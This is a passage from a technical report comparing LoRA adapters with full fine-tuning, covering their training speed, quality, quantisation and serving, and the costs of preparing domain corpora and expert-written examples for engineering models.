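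In *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, Ko (2025) timed the forward and backward passes of three small models on an A100, excluding the optimiser step. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) trained three other models on grid puzzles and recorded the time per epoch (one pass through the training data). The table gives Ko's results for inputs of 1,024 tokens.

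| Model and measurement | Source | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, forward and backward | Wang and colleagues | 337 ms | 332 ms | −1% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B), forward and backward | Ko | 343 ms | 437 ms | +28% |
| GPT-2 Medium (345M), forward and backward | Ko | 107 ms | 139 ms | +30% |
| TinyLlama (1.1B), forward and backward | Ko | 205 ms | 229 ms | +11% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, one epoch | Nishat and colleagues | 52.8 min | 53.5 min | +1% |
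| Qwen1.5-MoE (14.3B, 2.7B active), one epoch | Nishat and colleagues | 372 min | 319 min | −14% |
| T5Gemma (2B), one epoch | Nishat and colleagues | 14.1 min | 27.2 min | +93% |

None of these runs came close to saving a third. Ko's explanation is that an adapter adds several small multiplications to every matrix, and the GPU runs them one after another, with a short delay to start each. The results for GPT-2 Medium are consistent with a fixed delay, since the adapters added about 30 milliseconds whether the input had 512 or 1,024 tokens. In GPT-2 XL, however, doubling the input length roughly doubled the extra time, from 45 to 95 milliseconds, so moving data is a more likely cause there. Each adapter reads a full-sized input and writes a full-sized output but does very little arithmetic in between.

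All these models are small, and larger ones should come closer to the theoretical saving because their main multiplications take up a larger share of the time. He and colleagues add that LoRA can speed up training across several GPUs because the GPUs have less data to exchange. In one common arrangement, each GPU processes different text, and the GPUs combine their gradients after every step. Training all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model produces 16 GB of gradients, compared with about 0.17 GB for the 84-million-parameter adapter.

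LoRA also speeds up training when full fine-tuning does not fit in memory. In the survey's measurements of Llama 2 7B, LoRA was 1.9 times as fast as full fine-tuning on a 24 GB card. Skipping a third of the arithmetic can make training at most 1.5 times as fast, so some of the gain must have had another cause. Full fine-tuning needed 60 GB, so it probably lost time moving data on and off the card.

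Stopping the backward pass early saves more time than shrinking the adapter. Ko compared LoRA on Llama 2 7B with a method that trains selected columns of the existing weight matrices and so adds no extra multiplications. Training took 7 hours 17 minutes with LoRA and 6 hours 4 minutes with the other method. Leaving the lowest quarter of the layers untrained cut the second figure to 5 hours 16 minutes, because the error signal no longer had to travel through those layers, and the score on a general knowledge test stayed almost the same. Leaving the lower half untrained cut the time to 4 hours 19 minutes, but most of the improvement in the score disappeared.

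### Longer schedules

A LoRA run may also need more steps than full fine-tuning. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose the next step in a logical proof. They made the problems harder each time the model reached 98 per cent accuracy, and compared how much training each method needed to reach the same difficulty.

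| Method | Training steps | Arithmetic relative to full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 27,575 | 1.00 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 31,200 | 0.85 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 43,125 | 0.95 |

The extra steps cancelled most of the expected reduction in computation. The smaller adapter used less computation per step than full fine-tuning but needed so many more steps that it used more overall. It learned most slowly at the beginning, and had used nearly twice as much computation as full fine-tuning by the time it mastered the easier problems. Huang and colleagues calculated these totals from the 4N rule and did not measure running time. If a LoRA step takes as long as a full one, as it nearly did for Qwen3-1.7B, the rank-8 run would take about 56 per cent longer than full fine-tuning. They trained each version only once, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

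LoRA also saved little computation when Chebbi and Kolade trained EnergyGPT on engineering text. They used the same data and batch size for full fine-tuning and LoRA, and stopped each run when its loss on held-out text no longer improved. Full fine-tuning took 3,040 steps and LoRA took 4,400. Each LoRA step needed about two thirds of the arithmetic, but there were 45 per cent more of them, so the LoRA run needed about 97 per cent as many operations. Chebbi and Kolade describe LoRA's training cost as significantly lower, which their step counts do not support if cost is measured in operations. They also trained both versions on the same four A100s, so they did not take advantage of LoRA's lower memory requirement.

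In the grid-puzzle experiments, the best LoRA run for Qwen3-1.7B lasted 25 epochs and used 89 GPU-hours, while the best full fine-tuning run lasted 20 epochs and used 70. Their accuracy was nearly the same. For T5Gemma, the LoRA run used fewer GPU-hours in total than full fine-tuning because it lasted 10 epochs instead of 30, even though each epoch was slower. It reached only about half the accuracy of full fine-tuning.

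An organisation should therefore budget about as many GPU-hours for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, without counting on a saving. For a run of 79 H100-hours, even the full one-third saving would be only about $160 at CoreWeave's list price. LoRA's practical benefit is that the run fits on fewer or cheaper GPUs.

### Storing the base model in four bits

QLoRA, introduced in 2023, applies LoRA to a base model whose weights have been through quantisation, which means rounding them to a small set of allowed values. Four bits can distinguish 16 values. The software compresses each matrix as follows:

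1. It divides the weights into blocks of 64 and records the largest absolute value in each block as the block's scale.
2. It divides every weight in the block by the scale, which gives numbers between −1 and 1.
3. It rounds each number to the nearest of 16 fixed levels and stores the level's four-bit code. The levels lie closer together near zero, where most weights are.

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.080 and another is 0.030. Dividing 0.030 by 0.080, the block's scale, gives 0.375, and the nearest level is about 0.338. Multiplying that level by the scale gives 0.027, which is 10 per cent below the original weight. The scales also need storage, but QLoRA compresses them too, which brings the total to about 4.1 bits per weight. Common software also leaves the tables that translate between tokens and numbers at 16 bits. For Llama 3.1 8B this adds about 1.6 GB, so the 5 GB in the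 memory table is closer to 7 GB.

Quantisation does not reduce the arithmetic, because the GPU converts each block back to 16 bits before multiplying. This conversion takes extra time. The adapter stays at higher precision.

Chebbi and Kolade warn that four-bit weights can make calculations unstable and reduce quality on tasks sensitive to precision, such as arithmetic. That could add to the numerical errors language models already make in engineering work. One unusually large weight also makes the rounding coarser for the other 63 in its block. Training can correct some of the damage, but only as far as a low-rank adapter allows.

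Another risk arises after training. The adapter has learned to correct the rounded weights, so adding it to the original 16-bit weights produces a slightly different model from the one the team trained. Compressing the result then introduces new rounding errors. The team should therefore test the model in exactly the form that engineers will use.

### Many adapters on one base model

An adapter is small enough to store and copy easily. At 2 bytes per parameter, EnergyGPT's adapter takes up about 21 MB and the full model 16 GB. Thinking Machines Lab lists quick setup and easy transfer between machines among the reasons for LoRA's popularity.

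The difference grows with the number of tasks. Suppose a firm wants separate versions of an 8-billion-parameter model for 20 tasks, such as writing scripts for one design tool or summarising one kind of inspection report. Twenty fully trained models would take up 320 GB. One base model and 20 adapters, each with rank 32 and applied to every matrix, would take up 19.4 GB, including 3.4 GB for the adapters.

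The firm can merge an adapter into the base weights once, by calculating W₀ + (α/r)BA before the model answers any questions, or store it separately and merge it when running the model, as Chebbi and Kolade do. A merged model runs exactly as fast as the base model, but it is a full-sized copy that serves only one task.

Alternatively, the server can keep the adapter separate and calculate two products for each input x:

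output = W₀x + (α/r) × B(Ax)

Every task uses the same W₀, so the server can process requests for different tasks in one batch. It multiplies all the inputs by W₀ together, then adds the output of the right adapter to each result. The base model and all 20 adapters would fit on one 80 GB GPU, with about 60 GB left for handling requests, whereas 20 merged models would need at least five of these GPUs. But the small extra multiplications that slow down training also slow down every answer.

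Each adapter is a correction to the weights of the shared base model and will not work properly with any other model, so a firm that replaces the base model has to retrain all 20.

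## How much quality low-rank adapters give up

LoRA can change each weight matrix only by a low-rank correction, while full fine-tuning can change it in any way. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much this restriction reduces quality. When NVIDIA's team trained adapters on chip-design text, the model improved less than a quarter as much as it did with full training. Thinking Machines Lab found no difference between the two methods on small and medium-sized datasets. The amount of training text explains much of this conflict, but the teams also differed in how carefully they tuned LoRA and which matrices they adapted.

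### Continued pretraining on billions of tokens

Liu and colleagues repeated the continued pretraining of ChipNeMo's 13-billion-parameter model with two adapters, one with 26.4 million parameters (rank about 32) and one with 211.2 million (rank about 256). The chip-design score in the table averages multiple-choice tests on hardware design, tool scripting, bug reports and circuits. The coding problems are in Python and Verilog, a language that describes circuits.

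| Training | Chip design | General knowledge | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | 55.4 | 18.9 |
| LoRA, 26.4 million parameters | 49.0 | 55.0 | 13.0 |
| LoRA, 211.2 million parameters | 49.6 | 54.2 | 15.3 |
| Full | 57.7 | 54.0 | 27.2 |

Full training raised the chip-design score by 10.6 points, while the larger adapter raised it by 2.5. Both adapters made the model worse at coding. Making the adapter eight times larger added only 0.6 points in chip design, which suggests that adapter size alone doesn't explain the gap.

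LoRA can probably do better than it did in the trial. Liu and colleagues trained the adapters with the settings they had chosen for full training, including a learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Later studies found that adapters need a rate at least ten times as high as full training does. The team also adapted only the attention matrices, which later experiments found to be a poor choice.

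Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They searched for the best learning rate for each method and applied LoRA to every matrix in the layers, at ranks of 16, 64 and 256. They trained Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of either Python code or mathematical web pages.

Full training still did clearly better than LoRA. After 20 billion tokens of code, the fully trained model solved 26.3 per cent of a set of Python problems and the rank-256 LoRA model solved 22.4 per cent. Full training had already reached 21.8 per cent after 4 billion tokens, so LoRA needed about five times as much text for a similar result. On school mathematics problems, the best scores were 29.3 per cent for full training and 20.3 per cent for LoRA. The gap widened in both fields as the amount of text grew.

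LoRA preserved more of the model's earlier abilities than full training did when the new text was code. On tests of common sense and school science, the rank-256 model averaged 61.7 per cent after 20 billion tokens, compared with 54.5 per cent for the fully trained one. After the mathematical text, the two were nearly equal, at 61.6 and 61.3 per cent. That text is mostly ordinary English, so training on it probably did less damage to the model's earlier abilities.

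### Fine-tuning on thousands of examples

The same team found a much smaller gap in supervised fine-tuning. On 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, the rank-256 adapter solved 49.8 per cent of the Python problems, and full fine-tuning reached 49.7 per cent at its best. Smaller adapters did worse, with 41.7 per cent at rank 64 and 35.8 per cent at rank 16. In mathematics, the rank-64 adapter came close to full fine-tuning, with 62.4 per cent against 64.2 per cent. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems written in English are closer to the base model's training data.

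*LoRA Without Regret*, a more systematic study from Thinking Machines Lab, trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public datasets, one of general instructions and one of worked reasoning. It varied the rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate each time. With high-rank adapters, the loss fell along nearly the same curve as with full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters followed that curve at first, then improved more slowly after a point that depended on their rank.

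In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter matched full training. Thinking Machines Lab explains this by how little the model learns from each attempt, which is not much more than whether the answer was right. At one bit per attempt, 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each supply 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that information. By the same reasoning, a small adapter should be enough for a firm that trains a model on pass-or-fail results from a simulator.

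Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in these findings. The company announced its LoRA training service, Tinker, in the same week as the study (Kellogg, 2025, *ThinkyMachines*).

### The Baseten study

The broadest comparison on commercial tasks comes from Baseten, a company that sells model hosting and training. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine dense Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The data came from four Baseten customers, whose tasks the study labels security, leasing, support and docs. Each run made one pass through 5,000 examples. The adapters had rank 64 and covered every matrix in the layers.

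The team made 72 matched comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning, across nine models, four datasets and two batch sizes. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss on held-out examples in all 72, but the margins were small. LoRA achieved a median of 98 per cent of full fine-tuning's improvement over the base model, and the medians for individual models ranged from 97 to 99 per cent. The average gap in loss narrowed as models grew, from 0.008 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.003 at 32 billion.

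Three results bear directly on how an organisation should set up such a run:

- **Learning rate:** A rate of 10⁻³ suited LoRA at every model size, about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Using it everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 compared with tuning each run separately. At three times that rate, some runs became unstable, and 38 ended no better than the base model.
- **Rank:** On two Qwen3 models, the loss was 0.006 to 0.010 higher at rank 8 than at rank 64. Rank 32 came within 0.003 of rank 64, and rank 128 improved on it by less than 0.001 at most. O'Neill and colleagues did not retune the learning rate for each rank.
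- **Epochs:** The loss on held-out examples stopped improving after about two passes through the data. Adding new examples helped more than repeating old ones. At the same number of training steps, replacing repeated passes over 5,000 examples with 10,000 different examples cut the loss by an average of 16 per cent.

In about half of the combinations of model, method and task, longer training also made the models worse at following instructions unrelated to the task. O'Neill and colleagues measured this with IFEval, a test of general instructions such as limits on length. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.78 before fine-tuning, 0.73 after two epochs of full fine-tuning on the support data, and 0.34 after eight. LoRA preserved this ability no better than full fine-tuning.

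This seems to contradict Biderman and colleagues' finding that LoRA forgets less, though the learning rate may partly explain the difference. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, even when both methods fit the new task equally well, but can forget more at high learning rates. That result comes from RoBERTa, a small older model, so it is only weak evidence about Baseten's much larger ones.

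On the customers' own evaluations, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning, with a clear lead on leasing. These scores are not fully independent of the training data, because a model created the training examples by revising its answers until they passed the same evaluation. A high score therefore shows that the trained model learned to satisfy that evaluation. Baseten also benefits if customers believe that inexpensive adapters work well, although its most consistent finding, that LoRA never had the lower loss, favours full fine-tuning.

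### EnergyGPT trained both ways

Baseten's datasets contained between 0.65 and 15 million tokens of desired output, far less than an engineering firm's archive. EnergyGPT's corpus of about 2.17 billion tokens is closer in size. Chebbi and Kolade tested the fully trained version and the rank-32 LoRA version on 476 questions about energy. Human experts scored the 143 open-ended answers from 0 to 10.

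| Measure | Base model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | about 0.77 (estimate) | 0.759 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, 233 questions | 73% | 89% | 86% |
| True or false, 100 statements | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Factual and technical quality | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.76 |
| Clarity and communication | 4.26 | 5.47 | 6.17 |

Chebbi and Kolade state that full fine-tuning cut perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by roughly 5 per cent, and the estimate for the base model is based on that figure. If they measured the cut from the base model, LoRA achieved only about a quarter of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss, compared with 98 per cent in the Baseten study.

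LoRA improved the model's writing much more than its factual and technical quality. It achieved about two thirds of full fine-tuning's gain in communication but only about a quarter of its gain in factual and technical quality, an improvement small enough to be due to chance. Full fine-tuning had its largest factual advantage on the hardest questions. LoRA scored higher on multiple choice, but only by about seven questions out of 233, which is within the margin of error. Multiple choice also requires less knowledge than writing an answer unaided.

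LoRA did not save much training time, because it needed 45 per cent more steps than full fine-tuning. If each LoRA step was a third faster, the run would have taken about six days, as long as full fine-tuning. It would have taken nearly nine days if the steps took equally long, and O'Neill and colleagues found almost equal step times for the two methods on their own hardware.

### Does an adapter run out of room?

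These results suggest that an adapter has enough capacity to learn a format, a style or a narrow task, but not to absorb billions of tokens of new knowledge. A plausible reason is that a report template is one pattern repeated across thousands of examples, so a small correction can capture it. Facts such as the meaning of each register in a chip have little in common, so the model has to store them separately.

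A rough test is to divide the number of training tokens by the number of adapter parameters. The table gives this ratio for the experiments above. The adapter sizes for Biderman and colleagues and O'Neill and colleagues are calculated from the rank and the dimensions of the models' matrices.

| Experiment | Training tokens | Adapter parameters | Tokens per parameter | Result for LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
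| O'Neill and colleagues, 8B models | 0.65–15 million | about 170 million | less than 0.1 | 98–99% of full gain in loss |
| Biderman and colleagues, code fine-tuning, rank 256 | 73 million | 640 million | 0.1 | equal |
| Biderman and colleagues, code fine-tuning, rank 16 | 73 million | 40 million | 1.8 | 35.8%, against 49.7% |
| Biderman and colleagues, code pretraining, rank 256 | 20 billion | 640 million | 31 | 22.4%, against 26.3% |
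| ChipNeMo, larger adapter | 24.1 billion | 211 million | 114 | 24% of full gain in chip design |
| EnergyGPT | 2.17 billion | 10.5 million | 207 | about 25% of full gain in factual quality |
| ChipNeMo, smaller adapter | 24.1 billion | 26.4 million | 913 | 18% of full gain in chip design |

The pattern fits the capacity explanation. LoRA equals or nearly equals full training when the adapter has many more parameters than the training data has tokens, and falls well short when there are at least a hundred tokens per parameter. There is no sharp threshold, though. At rank 64, Biderman and colleagues' adapters had about 0.5 tokens per parameter in code and 0.6 in mathematics, yet fell eight points short of full training in code and less than two in mathematics. The amount of new information in the data probably matters more than the number of tokens.

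Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning*, tested knowledge and skills separately. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, using counterfactual statements, medical exam questions and database queries, and tuned both methods for each task. On the counterfactual statements, which the models could not have learned before, full fine-tuning scored at least 4.2 points higher than the best adapter. LoRA did better on the medical questions in every model, and the two methods were close to equal on database queries. The capacity explanation predicts the advantage of full fine-tuning on new facts.

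In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues took the change that full fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and replaced it with its closest rank-128 approximation. The changes from the factual task were the easiest to compress, though they should have been the hardest if facts need high-rank changes. Measured by squared size, the approximation omitted 45 per cent of a typical matrix's change for facts, compared with 60 per cent for database queries and 64 per cent for medical questions.

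The compressed model kept more than 90 per cent of its gain on facts, but it lost 4.9 points, more than on either of the other tasks. Some of what the approximation left out must therefore have mattered. But a larger adapter did not reliably help. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the factual score was 70.6 per cent at rank 8, 61.3 at rank 32 and 70.9 at rank 128. If the adapter's capacity were the only limit, the score should have risen steadily with rank. A good solution may be harder to reach in training when only two thin matrices can be adjusted.

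The capacity explanation is therefore a useful rule of thumb but an unreliable way to choose a rank. For the firm with 2 billion tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model, a rank-256 adapter on every matrix would have about 700 million parameters, or roughly three tokens per parameter. That ratio lies between those of the fine-tuning runs where LoRA did well and the pretraining runs where it did not. Since full training would cost only $500 to $1,100 at list price, the firm has little reason to risk using an adapter for this stage.

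### Tuning effort and the choice of matrices

Some of the gap in the engineering experiments comes from how the teams set up LoRA. Both ChipNeMo and EnergyGPT adapted only the attention matrices. Thinking Machines Lab found that this works worse than adapting the other large matrices in each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the other matrices, although each had about 0.25 billion trained parameters.

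Both projects also trained in batches of 256 passages. Thinking Machines Lab found that large batches can hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and that raising the rank does not help. EnergyGPT's adapter was trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, five times the rate for full fine-tuning but a tenth of what O'Neill and colleagues recommend. Their recommendation comes from much shorter runs, so it might not suit a corpus of billions of tokens.

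Tuning learning rates unequally can by itself create a gap between full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, trained models with 400 million parameters to recognise unsafe prompts. With conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning beat low-rank adapters by 2 to 3 percentage points. When the team ran the same learning-rate search for both methods, the difference disappeared in the one model type they tested this way.

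Alderete and colleagues also found that the content of the training examples can matter more than the method. Teaching the LoRA model to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict raised accuracy by 4 points, while adding a meaningless sentence of the same length had no effect. A firm that wants a model to sort bug reports might therefore gain more from asking its engineers to explain their labels than from switching to full fine-tuning.

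Random variation is another problem. Alderete and colleagues trained most versions 15 times with different random seeds, but Chebbi and Kolade trained each version of EnergyGPT once. In a simulation that Alderete and colleagues cite, comparisons with one run per method missed about three in four real improvements and showed a false one about a tenth of the time.

Better tuning is unlikely to close the whole gap between LoRA and full training in continued pretraining. Biderman and colleagues searched for the best learning rates and adapted every matrix, but full training still performed much better. Thinking Machines Lab, despite its commercial interest in LoRA, also accepts that LoRA does worse on very large datasets that resemble pretraining data.

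### Low loss and correct engineering

Thinking Machines Lab and O'Neill and colleagues base their main claims on loss, which is only an indirect measure of engineering accuracy. Loss averages over every token, but one wrong token can make an engineering answer wrong. Suppose a model writing a 2,000-token calculation gives the correct value of one critical digit a probability of only 0.01. This adds 4.6 to the total loss, or 0.0023 per token, which is less than the difference O'Neill and colleagues measured between ranks 16 and 64, yet it could make the whole calculation wrong.

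Loss is still useful for choosing settings. When O'Neill and colleagues kept the model, dataset and method fixed, runs with lower loss generally scored higher on the customers' evaluations. This relationship did not hold when they compared model families or trained for more epochs. Loss rose between two and eight epochs, while the evaluation scores stayed level or improved.

ChipNeMo provides a more extreme case. Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model again at 60 times the original learning rate. Its final training loss was even lower than the 13-billion-parameter model's, but its chip-design score was only 25.5, down from 49.8 at the original rate.

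None of these teams combined equal tuning for both methods, adapters on every matrix and tests that ran the output in real engineering tools. The firm with 2 billion tokens could make that comparison itself. Training its model both ways would cost roughly $1,000 to $2,200 at list price, and it could test the results against its own scripts and past calculations.

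## What the data and the people cost

The engineering firm in the earlier examples would pay $500 to $1,100 at list price to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 2 billion tokens, if it already had clean text and knew which settings to use. In practice, people have to find the documents, check the rights to them, extract the text, write example answers and run the training repeatedly until it works. This work usually costs far more than the final training run.

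### From archive to text

Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal, tax and news information, adapted an open-weight model for legal work in 2026 and named it Thomson. Kardos-Nyheim writes in *How we built Thomson* (2026) that even finding the content inside the company was a substantial exercise. The team then checked the rights to it, cleaned it, removed duplicates and chose material by measuring its effect on the model. So far the team has used less than a tenth of the company's content for continued pretraining.

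A firm can hold a document without having the right to train a model on it. Engineering archives contain many standards bought under licence, vendors' manuals, and drawings that customers supplied in confidence. Somebody has to read the terms before training, because removing a document's content from a model's weights is much harder than deleting the file from a retrieval store.

Usage rights can also limit how much text a project has. In *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing*, Pak and Barati Farimani (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University adapted models to industrial 3D printing using only open-access articles from four journals. This gave them 1,704 articles, or about 29 million tokens. NVIDIA had 23.1 billion tokens of its own material for ChipNeMo, roughly 800 times as much.

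Extracting text from PDFs is also a problem, because a PDF records where each character sits on the page but often not which characters form an equation or a table. Extraction software may turn 2.1 × 10⁵ into 2.1 × 105, or separate the values in a table from their column headings. Training on such text teaches the model wrong numbers.

For EnergyGPT, Chebbi and Kolade extracted text and equations from about 40,000 scientific papers, some from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. They repaired broken equations, corrected character-recognition errors, and removed publisher details, acknowledgements and citation markers. Pak and Barati Farimani's software relied on a consistent article layout, so it missed some captions and keywords in early issues. They generated training examples from the captions, so the missing captions left them with fewer examples.

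People cannot check all of this by hand. At $100 an hour including overheads, the rate assumed for an engineer's time throughout this section, spending five minutes on each of 40,000 papers would cost about $333,000. Checking one paper in a hundred would cost about $3,300 and should reveal systematic faults such as lost exponents, but it would miss most isolated errors.

The number of documents is a poor guide to the number of tokens. EnergyGPT's papers yielded 1.8 billion tokens, about 45,000 per paper, compared with 17,000 for each of the Carnegie Mellon articles. Equations written out as code take many tokens, which may explain part of the difference. A firm should run a few hundred of its own documents through the extraction software before estimating the size of its corpus.

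### Filtering and removing duplicates

Chebbi and Kolade also searched for energy-related text in the Pile, a public collection of English text from 22 sources. They narrowed it down in three steps:

1. A classifier rated each document's quality, and they kept those rated high or medium. This left about 107 million documents.
2. They removed exact copies by computing a short code from each document, since identical texts produce identical codes. They then removed near-copies, which left about 94 million.
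3. They wrote reference queries on energy topics and converted the queries and documents into lists of numbers, as retrieval software does. They kept a document if its similarity to any query exceeded 0.8, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. About 133,000 documents passed.

Only one web document in 700 survived the last filtering step. The documents that remained supplied 0.34 billion tokens, less than a fifth of what the 40,000 papers supplied. An organisation with a good technical library should therefore start with that library before filtering the web.

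The computing for this kind of filter is cheap. Running the first 512 tokens of each of 94 million documents through a 300-million-parameter model would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is roughly 24 H100-hours, or $150 at CoreWeave's list price. Choosing the queries and the cutoff is harder. Similarity scores vary between models, so a cutoff of 0.8 may be strict with one model and lax with another. Somebody who knows the field has to read documents on both sides of the cutoff.

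Duplicates are a particular problem in engineering archives, where a report may exist as a draft, a review copy and several issued revisions. Training on all of them wastes computing time and gives old values the same standing as current ones. Software that removes near-copies keeps one version from each group, but if two revisions differ only in an allowable stress, it may discard the one in force. To identify the right version, the firm has to supply revision dates or approval records, which old archives often lack.

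### Choosing the mixture

A corpus rarely contains the right proportions of each kind of text. Nearly half of what Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA collected for ChipNeMo was source code for chip designs, much of it without explanatory comments. They halved the amount of this code and repeated the documentation, some of it up to four times.

| Source | Tokens collected | Tokens used in training |
|---|---|---|
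| Design source code | 11.9 billion | 5.9 billion |
| Documentation | 4.5 billion | 8.2 billion |
| Bug summaries | 2.4 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Verification material | 2.3 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Other internal material | 2.0 billion | 2.9 billion |
| Wikipedia and public code | 2.2 billion | 2.2 billion |

They also gave extra weight to scripts that people had written for design tools, because the model was meant to write them too. They had already sorted files by type and separated human writing from machine output, which chip-design software produces in large quantities.

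Liu and colleagues did not limit the corpus to material relevant to their three tasks, because they expected the additional knowledge to help. Thomson Reuters was more selective. Selecting text by its measured effect requires good tests and repeated training runs, while including everything requires only more GPU-hours. For a firm with a few billion tokens, including everything costs less.

Some bad text will still get into the training data. ChipNeMo's training loss jumped at similar steps in both model sizes, and Liu and colleagues suspected bad data at those points in the corpus. They left it in because the loss on held-out text did not get noticeably worse. When the learning rate is low, finding and removing a few bad batches may not be worth an engineer's time.

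### How much text is enough

The Carnegie Mellon study used a small corpus of around 57 million tokens. Pak and Barati Farimani built it from article text, more than 24,000 extracted images and about 20,000 training examples generated from the captions. They trained LoRA adapters for Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (8 billion) and Gemma 4 (31 billion). Training had three stages (text, images, then questions and descriptions), and each took about 36 hours on three workstation GPUs, for a total of roughly 324 GPU-hours.

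Adapting Gemma 3 raised its score on 127 multiple-choice questions about 3D printing from about 88 to 93 per cent, a gain of only six questions that might not recur on a different set. The fully trained version also did better than the original at spotting faults in layers of metal powder and at identifying machines from photographs. However, training on images made all three models worse at some defect-recognition tasks, and Gemma 3 predicted the size of the melted zone best after training on text alone.

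Of the Gemma 4 versions, the unadapted one scored highest on the multiple-choice questions and on recognising printing defects. On the short-answer questions, Gemma 4 scored above 75 out of 127, while the two smaller models scored around 15. Switching to a larger, newer model therefore raised scores on these questions much more than adapting an older one. A likely reason is that Gemma 4's developers may already have trained it on many of the open-access articles, since these are public. Unpublished specifications would not have this problem, so the amount of text that is new to the base model matters more than the total amount.

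Pak and Barati Farimani suggest that 45 million tokens of text were enough for Gemma 3 because their field is narrow. They contrast this with an earlier study that used about 24 billion tokens to cover biomedicine, computer science, news and product reviews. They trained on only one size of corpus, so their experiment does not show whether more articles would have helped.

Scaling laws offer a way to find out. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to several training runs, that predicts loss from the amount of data, the size of the model or the computing used. For data, a common form is:

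L(D) = E + B ÷ D^β

D is the number of tokens, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited text of the same kind, and B and β are constants fitted to the runs. Each doubling of D multiplies the part of the loss above E by 2^−β. In 2024, Que and colleagues published the D-CPT Law, a version for continued pretraining that also includes model size and the share of domain text in the mixture. The constants depend on the base model and the field, so a firm has to fit its own.

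Three small runs are enough for a first estimate. Suppose the firm trains its 8-billion-parameter model on 250 million, 500 million and 1 billion tokens, and the loss on held-out documents is 1.40, 1.30 and 1.22. The first doubling cut the loss by 0.10 and the second by 0.08, or 0.8 times as much. The formula predicts a further cut of 0.064 from using all 2 billion tokens, and another 0.051 from gathering 2 billion more. The three runs would cost about $430 at list price, much less than clearing and cleaning a second archive that might add little.

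The forecast applies only to more text of the same kind, and a lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers. Measured scores also show diminishing returns. In Biderman and colleagues' experiments with code, training on five times as much text raised the fully trained model's score by less than five percentage points.

Light training on a small corpus may also leave a model's chat ability intact, so that the team does not need to restore it with general examples. Pak and Barati Farimani got much better results from the version of Gemma 3 already trained to follow instructions than from the base model. NVIDIA found the opposite with ChipNeMo, perhaps because it changed every parameter over billions of tokens, while Pak and Barati Farimani trained small adapters on tens of millions.

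### What expert examples cost

Supervised fine-tuning needs examples of good answers, and for proprietary tools only the people who use them can write these. NVIDIA's experts wrote 1,152: 280 on design knowledge, 480 on tool scripts and 392 on bug reports. The cost of such a set is:

Cost = number of examples × (minutes per example ÷ 60) × hourly rate

Liu and colleagues do not give the time or pay involved, so the table shows a range of assumptions for a set of 1,152.

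| Time per example | $60 an hour | $100 an hour | $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | $17,300 | $28,800 | $43,200 |
| 30 minutes | $34,600 | $57,600 | $86,400 |
| 60 minutes | $69,100 | $115,200 | $172,800 |

Even the lowest figure is more than the $13,300 that continued pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter model would cost at CoreWeave's list price. An engineer may need only a few minutes to answer a question about a design, but writing, running and correcting a script can take an hour. A second engineer should also check each example. At $100 an hour, 30 minutes of writing and 15 minutes of checking cost $75 per example, or $86,400 for the set.

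The domain examples were probably worth the money. Adding them to the general chat data raised the correctness of ChipNeMo's scripts by up to 18 percentage points. The effect on its answers to engineers' questions was much smaller, at most 0.33 points on a ten-point scale. A firm with a limited budget should therefore consider using its experts' time for script examples and leaving factual questions to retrieval. Repeating a small set of examples is not a substitute for collecting more, because when Liu and colleagues trained on the domain examples more than once, the model began repeating irrelevant answers from them.

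Experts also disagree. Kardos-Nyheim cites a test in which three legal experts scored the same answers out of ten. Their scores differed by nearly two points on average, and their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training on such scores without resolving the differences teaches the model an average of several standards. Thomson Reuters trained its reviewers on worked examples, measured their agreement continuously and looked for flaws in the instructions when agreement fell. Engineers can settle some disputes by running a script or simulation, but that won't settle whether a summary of a failure left out something important.

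The company's hardest material took much longer than 30 minutes per item. Experienced lawyers spent months working full-time on scoring guides for research questions that listed everything a correct answer had to include. Others spent thousands of hours choosing between pairs of model outputs. At $100 an hour, one expert working full-time for three months costs about $45,000, and a senior specialist would cost more.

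### What generated examples can replace

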